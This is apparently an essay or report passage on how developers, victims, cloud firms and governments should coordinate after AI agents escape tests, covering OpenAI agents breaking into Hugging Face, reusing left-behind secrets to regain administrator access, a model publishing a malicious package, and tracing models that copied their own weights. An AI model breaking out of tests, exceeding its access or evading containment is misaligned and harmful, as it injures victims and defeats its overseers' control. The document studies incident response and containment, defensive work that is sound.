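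The parties then exchange technical indicators, which are details such as internet addresses, account names and times that others can look for in their own logs. These seldom reveal anything a customer told the developer in confidence. The victim should share indicators too, since it may have seen an address that the developer missed.

Normally, only the owner or issuer of a credential can cancel it. Replacing every credential the model could have read is safer than replacing only those it is known to have used, but cancelling a credential can break the systems that depend on it. A hospital, for example, may need an hour to move its booking system to a new key, so the hospital should choose when the old key is cancelled.

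The next step is to search for other victims. When OpenAI traced the agents' activity from Hugging Face, it found the four accounts they had entered on other services, and a few more that had been entered in unrelated tests. The agents had also used public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots. OpenAI found no break-in at those sites, but someone still needs to check them for stolen data.

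A developer can estimate how many victims it has missed if someone else searches independently. Suppose Larkfield finds 12 affected organisations in its logs. A cloud company that carried the agent's traffic finds 10, of which 8 are also on Larkfield's list. Larkfield has therefore found 80 per cent of the victims that the cloud company knows about. If it has found the same share of all victims, there are 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 in total. The two lists together name 14, so about one is missing from both. Larkfield should treat 15 as a minimum, because both searches are quite likely to miss the same intrusions that are hard to detect, which would make the estimate too low.

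The developer must also confirm that the escape is over. OpenAI got this wrong in early July. Staff rebuilt the internal service that the agents had overloaded and cancelled the agents' credentials, but agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. Stopping the escaped model also isn't enough if another model can use what it left behind. On July 19, agents running a different model found secrets that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's network.

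Ideally, someone who did not run the clean-up would check it before anyone restarts the test. The person who wants the results should not decide alone whether to restart. OpenAI says its revised plan includes clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In its technical report, the company adds that it will specify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves room for disagreement about when notice is appropriate.

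The last step is a joint review, which should include the victim because it knows which messages arrived too late or made no sense. OpenAI's technical report openly describes many of the company's technical failures, but it explains much less about why the people who noticed the first signs did not reach the people who could have acted. OpenAI says it is still reviewing that.

### Two investigations of one event

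For several days in July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same intrusion without knowing it. They spoke on July 17 about OpenAI's data as a Hugging Face customer, but made the connection only on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials.

Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by then, but the delay still caused problems. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack with its own AI models while OpenAI held the agents' logs. Stolen credentials stayed in the outside storage account, where the agents had made some of their files publicly accessible. The agents were also still attacking OpenAI's own network, and they gained control of a research cluster on July 19. The companies had spoken on July 17, and if they had made the connection that day, OpenAI would probably have stopped the model before it took over the cluster.

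Hugging Face had publicly attributed the intrusion to an AI agent on July 16. OpenAI was running agents in hacking tests, so it had a particular reason to ask whether this one was its own. Searching its recent test logs for "Hugging Face" would have taken very little effort, though the connection is much easier to see in hindsight than it was during an ordinary customer enquiry. If Hugging Face had found OpenAI's server name in its evidence by July 17, exchanging a short list of indicators would have settled the question that day, but it isn't clear that it had.

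When somebody publicly reports an unexplained intrusion by an AI agent, each developer that runs such agents should search its records within a day and tell the victim what it finds, even if it finds nothing. The victim could then rule out some suspects. A dishonest developer could lie, but that would be a serious risk because the victim may already have evidence to the contrary.

After the link was made, OpenAI also helped Hugging Face by admitting it to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. Smaller victims may need such help more. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) asked whether an organisation with few chips could usefully analyse such an attack. A developer whose agent has entered a small company's system should offer to do that analysis, or pay an independent firm to do it if the company doesn't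 want the developer to have access to its servers.

### The registry that acted alone

Coordination isn't always necessary. When a Claude model published a malicious package in April, the registry's own defences removed it after about an hour. Anthropic did not discover this until July, so the package would have stayed online for months if the registry had waited for a warning from the developer.

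The registry could remove the package because it had full authority to do so and only needed to recognise that the package was harmful. It didn't need to know who had written it or why. Hosts and credential issuers can often act on the same basis, and they should not wait for a complete explanation before cutting off something plainly dangerous.

Removing the package did not repair the 15 systems that had already run it or stop the model, which, as far as the registry's operators knew, went on to other things. Good local defences limit the harm from an escape in its first hours, when a warning is least likely to arrive. Someone with the logs still has to find the people those defences did not protect in time.

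### A model that nobody can find

So far the developer has been able to switch the model off. The developer can't do that if the model has copied its weights to machines nobody has located. That situation is close to the kind of "loss of control" that Gruetzemacher's work on incident management is meant to address.

Research on finding escaped models is at an early stage. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and the monitoring of weapons programmes to find out which traces of an uncontrolled AI an outsider might see. The paper lists 12, including transcripts that users post online, leaked keys in public code, and activity at a pace no human could sustain. It says that nobody has tested its methods on a real case, because nobody had confirmed one by June 2026.

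Bollinger and colleagues think the best place to look for an escaped agent is the small number of companies that run advanced models for others, because an agent that relies on such a company has to contact it for every step of its reasoning. This is convincing for an agent that uses a model over the internet, and the developer can usually cut off that agent's access without knowing where the rest of its program is. It is less convincing for a model that has taken its own weights, because that model doesn't need to contact anyone to reason.

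A stolen copy of a large model needs many specialised chips to run, and most people who want that many chips rent them. The cloud company then has account, billing and connection records. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of spotting unexpected copies as low from public information alone, but high if a regulator can see private records. They also warn that outsiders can see much less when a system runs entirely on someone's own machines.

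The developer should send warnings in roughly this order, starting with the companies that rent out enough chips to run the model. It should give them a digital fingerprint of the weight files so that they can look for an exact copy. It should also contact the issuers of any keys or payment accounts the model may hold, since a model that can't pay for chips will have difficulty keeping them. National cyber agencies and other developers come next. All of these organizations can search records that the public can't see.

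A public alert is harder to justify. It could reach a small data centre that the developer had never heard of, and people have a strong claim to know about a danger that nobody controls. But it could also prompt criminals to compete to find the weights, and the model might read it. It would probably produce many false alarms too. Suppose 200,000 organisations check their machines after a public alert and one in 200 wrongly reports that it has found the model. Investigators would have to examine 1,000 false reports and perhaps one true one. If Larkfield instead asked 40 cloud companies to search, it would receive a few reports from people who knew how to look.

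The developer should therefore start with private alerts and go public if those fail, or sooner if ordinary people can do something useful, such as ignoring calls from a model that is impersonating their bank. More general public alerts are easier to issue. For example, ASD's *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* advises organisations on reducing their risk. Such advice is useful before an escape, but a company can't use it to find out whether a particular model is on its servers.

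### Who may order a shutdown

A developer can stop its own copies of the model, and a cloud company can suspend a customer under its contract, so the people best placed to act often don't need an official order. Containment is harder when one of them refuses to act, or when the model is on a stranger's machine in a country whose authorities don't respond.

Few governments have a power designed for containing an escaped model. Perez found that American state laws on AI give nobody the authority to halt a running system. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That may work well for a model on the market, but a developer can't recall an escaped model without knowing where it is.

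In the United States, a judge can authorise a remote search of a computer even if technology has concealed its location. In 2021 the FBI obtained court permission to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of private computers, and tried to tell the owners afterwards. A court might allow agents to delete an escaped model in the same way. But a warrant requires probable cause to believe there is evidence of a crime, or something used to commit one, and it is unclear what crime has taken place when a model breaks in without any human intending it. This problem has already arisen in Australia, where the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

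Legislators could fill the gap with a narrow emergency power. A named official could order a host to disconnect specified machines for, say, 48 hours, after which a judge would have to approve any extension. The official should have to preserve the data and compensate any innocent owner. A government could abuse this power by calling an unwelcome service an escaped model, so the official should also have to show the judge evidence from the developer or an independent expert.

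Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three options if all these measures fail: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue one. The first two would disable hospitals and water systems along with the model, so they are mainly a reason to warn the cloud companies on the first day.

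### Lessons from health and nuclear alerts

Governments already have treaties for warning each other of dangers that cross borders. Two of the best known handle incomplete information differently.

Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005), a country must notify the WHO of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Five months later, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

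| | International Health Regulations | Nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|
| When a country must give notice | The event may be an international emergency, even if nobody has confirmed the cause | A release of radioactive material has happened or is likely, and may cross a border and matter for safety in another country |
| Who receives it | The WHO | Countries that are or may be physically affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency itself |
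| How soon | Within 24 hours of assessing the event; countries should be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours | "Forthwith" |
| Use of unofficial reports | The WHO may ask a country to verify them, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours | No similar procedure |
| Required content | Case numbers, laboratory results and other details, as they become available | Time, place, nature, likely cause and expected development, with updates |

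Rules like the WHO's would have required immediate notice of the Hugging Face intrusion. It was unusual, and it could easily have spread because the agents were collecting credentials from servers in four regions. The Medicare breach is less clear. It was also unusual, but officials considered the harm minor, and a single intrusion into one old portal might not suggest further spread. For such cases, the health rules sensibly let a country consult the WHO confidentially without formally notifying it.

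The nuclear approach would have been better for Services Australia in one respect, because the country in danger is notified as well as an international agency. Under a similar duty, the United States could have notified Australia in August. But both treaties bind governments, and American officials can't pass on an incident that OpenAI hasn't reported. A similar treaty for AI would therefore do little unless each country also required its developers to report escapes to the government.

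The WHO's system is the better guide for a model that nobody can locate. The nuclear convention assumes that the responsible country knows where the accident is, and reactors don't move. The health regulations were written for infections that may already be in several countries under different names, and they let the WHO act on information from outsiders. Under a similar rule for AI, a report from a volunteer group or a hacked company could oblige a government to find out within a day whether one of its developers was missing a model. The regulations allow a total of 72 hours for assessment and notice, which is also a reasonable limit for a developer's own alert.

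Neither treaty effectively penalizes countries that fail to report, and countries have reasons to keep quiet. A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists, much as a developer that reports an escape may lose customers. AI also has no counterpart to the WHO with the staff and trust needed to receive such reports. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body, independent of developers and of any single country, and think charities could fund it at first. That could provide an outside check quite soon, but a charity can't require a government to answer.

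### Sharing between rivals

Other developers often face the same danger. They may rent test networks from the same firm or use the same flawed software. OpenAI's announcement in July was enough to prompt Anthropic to search for intrusions, and it found three, so a rival may need very little information to act usefully.

Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding details, and OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" once its review was complete. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The report came out on August 26. Five weeks is reasonable for a document of that depth, but it would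 have been a long time for other developers to wait to hear about a flaw they could fix. OpenAI could have sent them a page of indicators privately within days, and perhaps it did.

The companies can already warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. There is no public sign that the important warnings of 2026 went through the forum. Google, for example, heard about its incidents from Irregular.

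Rival developers who share only technical indicators are unlikely to break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices or restrict output together. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators, or help each other stop a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. It also protects them from being sued for sharing, provided they remove irrelevant personal information. The Act defines a threat by what happens to a computer system rather than by who does it, so it seems to cover an AI agent.

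This protection covers the sharing of indicators but not the escape itself, so the victim could still sue over the break-in. The Act also creates no duty to share information, or to warn or act after receiving it. That should reassure a rival that is afraid to read a warning, but it doesn't excuse a developer that has a duty to warn for other reasons. Congress let the Act lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it for short periods, so companies should check that it is in force before they rely on it.

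A joint decision to stop selling a product is legally riskier. If Larkfield and two competitors agreed to withdraw their agents until they had all fixed a shared flaw, customers might be safer, but the companies would also have agreed to restrict output. Each company can reduce the legal risk by deciding for itself after it sees the evidence. If the danger requires them all to stop at once, a public authority should order it.

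AI security institutes could make it easier for developers to share warnings. They are public bodies that already test unreleased models, and a developer may trust them with details it wouldn't give a competitor. An institute could remove the company's name from an alert and send the rest to every developer that might have the same problem. Bollinger and colleagues also propose using the institutes to connect outside monitors with private records. But someone else should lead the response when an institute's own test goes wrong, because the institute is not neutral in that case. The British institute, for example, ran the test in which agents deceived real people in July. Most institutes also lack the power to compel anyone, and they can't help with an incident they don't know about. Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email, according to Information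 Age.

### What Australia's taskforce recommended

The Medicare breach led to the first government review of how to coordinate a response to an AI agent's intrusion. The prime minister's department ran the review with the cyber security coordinator, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and others, while the Australian Signals Directorate helped with a separate forensic investigation. On November 10, 2026, the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has not published the findings behind them.

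The third recommendation is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described this to reporters as mandatory reporting, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, but the recommendation only asks the government to consider it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and gives no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

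The fourth recommendation may do more for cooperation. It is that the government explore protections, similar to Australia's existing "limited use" rules, for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. Those rules restrict how officials can use what a company tells the cyber authorities during an incident, so that the company can ask for help without supplying evidence against itself. They do not give it immunity, since a regulator can still obtain the same facts elsewhere. This is a good balance for escapes because it encourages a developer to ask for help early and leaves it answerable for the harm.

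The review also recommends that officials consider criminal penalties, including a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Such penalties could make developers more careful to prevent escapes, but also more secretive about any that occur. The government could avoid this secrecy by treating a prompt, honest warning as evidence that the company took reasonable steps.

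Other recommendations concern the government's own readiness. Agencies are to reduce the number of systems reachable from the internet, train their staff, and consider by the end of 2026 how AI could affect the hazards in national crisis plans. The AI Safety Institute is to consider what capacity it needs for research and testing. The government also intends to create a regulator that would work with the institute, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The government has ordered a survey of weak government systems by March 2027.

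These measures would probably have helped in September, when OpenAI's email sat in a public mailbox and staff in Canberra worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready. A single contact point staffed at all hours would have helped more, and would cost very little. Head Topics reports that the government's AI standards, due by the end of 2026, will set out a proper way to notify the government. None of the recommendations reported so far would give an official the power to stop a running model, or require a developer to tell a private company that the developer's agent has broken into its systems. Services Australia would hear sooner next time because it is part of the government, but a private business, such as an Australian dental practice, might still not be told.
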